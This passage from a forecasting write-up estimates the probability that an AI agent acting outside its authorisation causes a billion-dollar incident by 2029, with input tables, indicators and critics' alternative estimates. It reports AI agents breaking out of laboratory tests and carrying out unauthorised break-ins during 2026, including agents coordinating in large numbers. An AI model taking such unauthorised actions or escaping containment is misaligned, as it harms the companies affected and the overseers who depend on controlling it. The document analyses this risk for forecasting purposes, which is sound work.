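| Agent incidents a year costing at least $1 million | Assumed, from a sourced count of 188 cases | 5 | 1 to 15 | 17% to 26% |
| Drop in frequency for a tenfold rise in size | Sourced | 5.5 times | 7 to 5 times | 18% to 21% |
| Chance that controls fail to contain the damage | Assumed | 30% | 10% to 60% | 18% to 23% |
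| Chance that the damage then reaches $1 billion | Assumed | 40% | 20% to 60% | 18% to 21% |
| Likelihood ratio for the events of 2026 | Assumed, from sourced events | 2 | 1 to 5 | 11% to 38% |

The other chances in the two routes are also assumptions, but changing any one of them by ten percentage points moves the answer by less than one percentage point.

Changing the likelihood ratio from its lowest value to its highest changes her answer by 27 points, more than any other input. Agents' share of large cyber incidents has the second-largest effect, at 13 points. Better statistics on past cyber losses would therefore help her less than learning how well unauthorised actions in a laboratory's tests predict what agents do in ordinary companies.

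If every input were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 3% or as high as 72%. She thinks this is unlikely, so she settles on a range of 10% to 40%. Another careful forecaster might choose a different range.

### The written judgement

An AI agent acting outside its authorisation will probably not cause $1 billion or more in damage in a single incident between December 2026 and the end of 2029. We put the chance at 10% to 40%, with 20% as our best single figure. Our confidence is low because no such incident has happened and most of our inputs are assumptions. Our estimate would be lower if agents had not broken out of laboratory tests in 2026, and higher if any of those incidents had caused nearly $1 billion in damage. We would raise it if an agent caused $100 million in damage, and lower it if a year passed in which no leading laboratory reported a break-in by its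 agents.

The full resolution criteria go with it as an attachment.

She also chooses three early indicators and writes down now how each would change her 20%. The likelihood ratios behind them are assumptions too.

| Date | Indicator | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | The FBI has reported cybercrime losses of at least $31 billion for 2026 | 25% | 18% |
| 31 December 2027 | An agent acting outside its authorisation has caused at least $100 million in damage since December 2026 | 45% | 13% |
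| 31 December 2028 | No leading laboratory has reported a break-in by its agents during 2028 | 8% | 24% |

The $31 billion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Its median expert predicted losses of that size for 2026 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and $25 billion if it progresses slowly. People commit most cybercrime, so this indicator warrants only a small adjustment.

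The $100 million indicator is more useful. Suppose an incident of at least $100 million happens by the end of 2027 in half of the futures that have a billion-dollar incident, and in 15% of the futures that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 3.3. In April, traders on Manifold gave a similar event a 22% chance of happening in 2026 alone, in a market that closes on 31 December.

Each updated figure in the table applies if she sees only that result. She shouldn't multiply the three ratios together, because the same advance in AI could raise cybercrime, costly accidents and break-ins at once.

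### How a critic could reach 50% or 8%

A critic who accepts every sourced fact here could still put the chance at 50% by changing two assumptions. He might assign the events of 2026 a ratio of 5, because agents coordinated in large numbers and OpenAI missed early warning signs. He might also attribute 15% of large cyber incidents to agents, because companies will connect agents to far more systems by 2029. OpenAI said in July that it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that they "could easily occur in financial markets", where a billion dollars is not a large loss.

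Other people's forecasts seem to support him. In October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar event an 80% chance of happening before 2032. Both questions count deaths as well as money, and neither requires the AI to be an agent acting outside its authorisation. If a third of the events the Manifold traders had in mind would meet the narrower criteria, their 62% becomes about 21%.

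The Forecasting Research Institute's survey can also be made to support a high figure. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If only a tenth of that is for losses of $100 billion, and losses of $1 billion are 30 times as frequent, as the power law implies, the chance of at least one $1 billion loss would be about 37%. But this figure includes attacks by people using AI, and it scales a survey answer using a power law that the experts may never have considered.

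The critic should be more careful with Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). It describes a survey in which experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to civilisation. The categories overlap heavily, so adding up their probabilities would count the same disasters many times. Treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a 62% chance by 2050 of an event that needs only 50 deaths.

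A critic on the other side could get 8%. She might give the events of 2026 a ratio of 1, because for the tests the laboratories had reduced some models' refusals to carry out cyberattacks, and ordinary customers get models with more safeguards. She might also give agents only 1% of large cyber incidents, because frightened companies limit what agents can reach, as the banks are doing. She could add that, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, large cyber incidents have become smaller, even if they seem more frequent.

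If companies published how often their agents break access rules in ordinary use, the two critics could test their main disagreement before 2030 by comparing that rate with the rate for the same agents in tests. If the rates were close, the critic with the lower estimate would have to give the events of 2026 more weight. If the rate in ordinary use were a thousand times lower, the critic with the higher estimate would have to give them less, although even a very low rate could produce many attempts once millions of agents are running.
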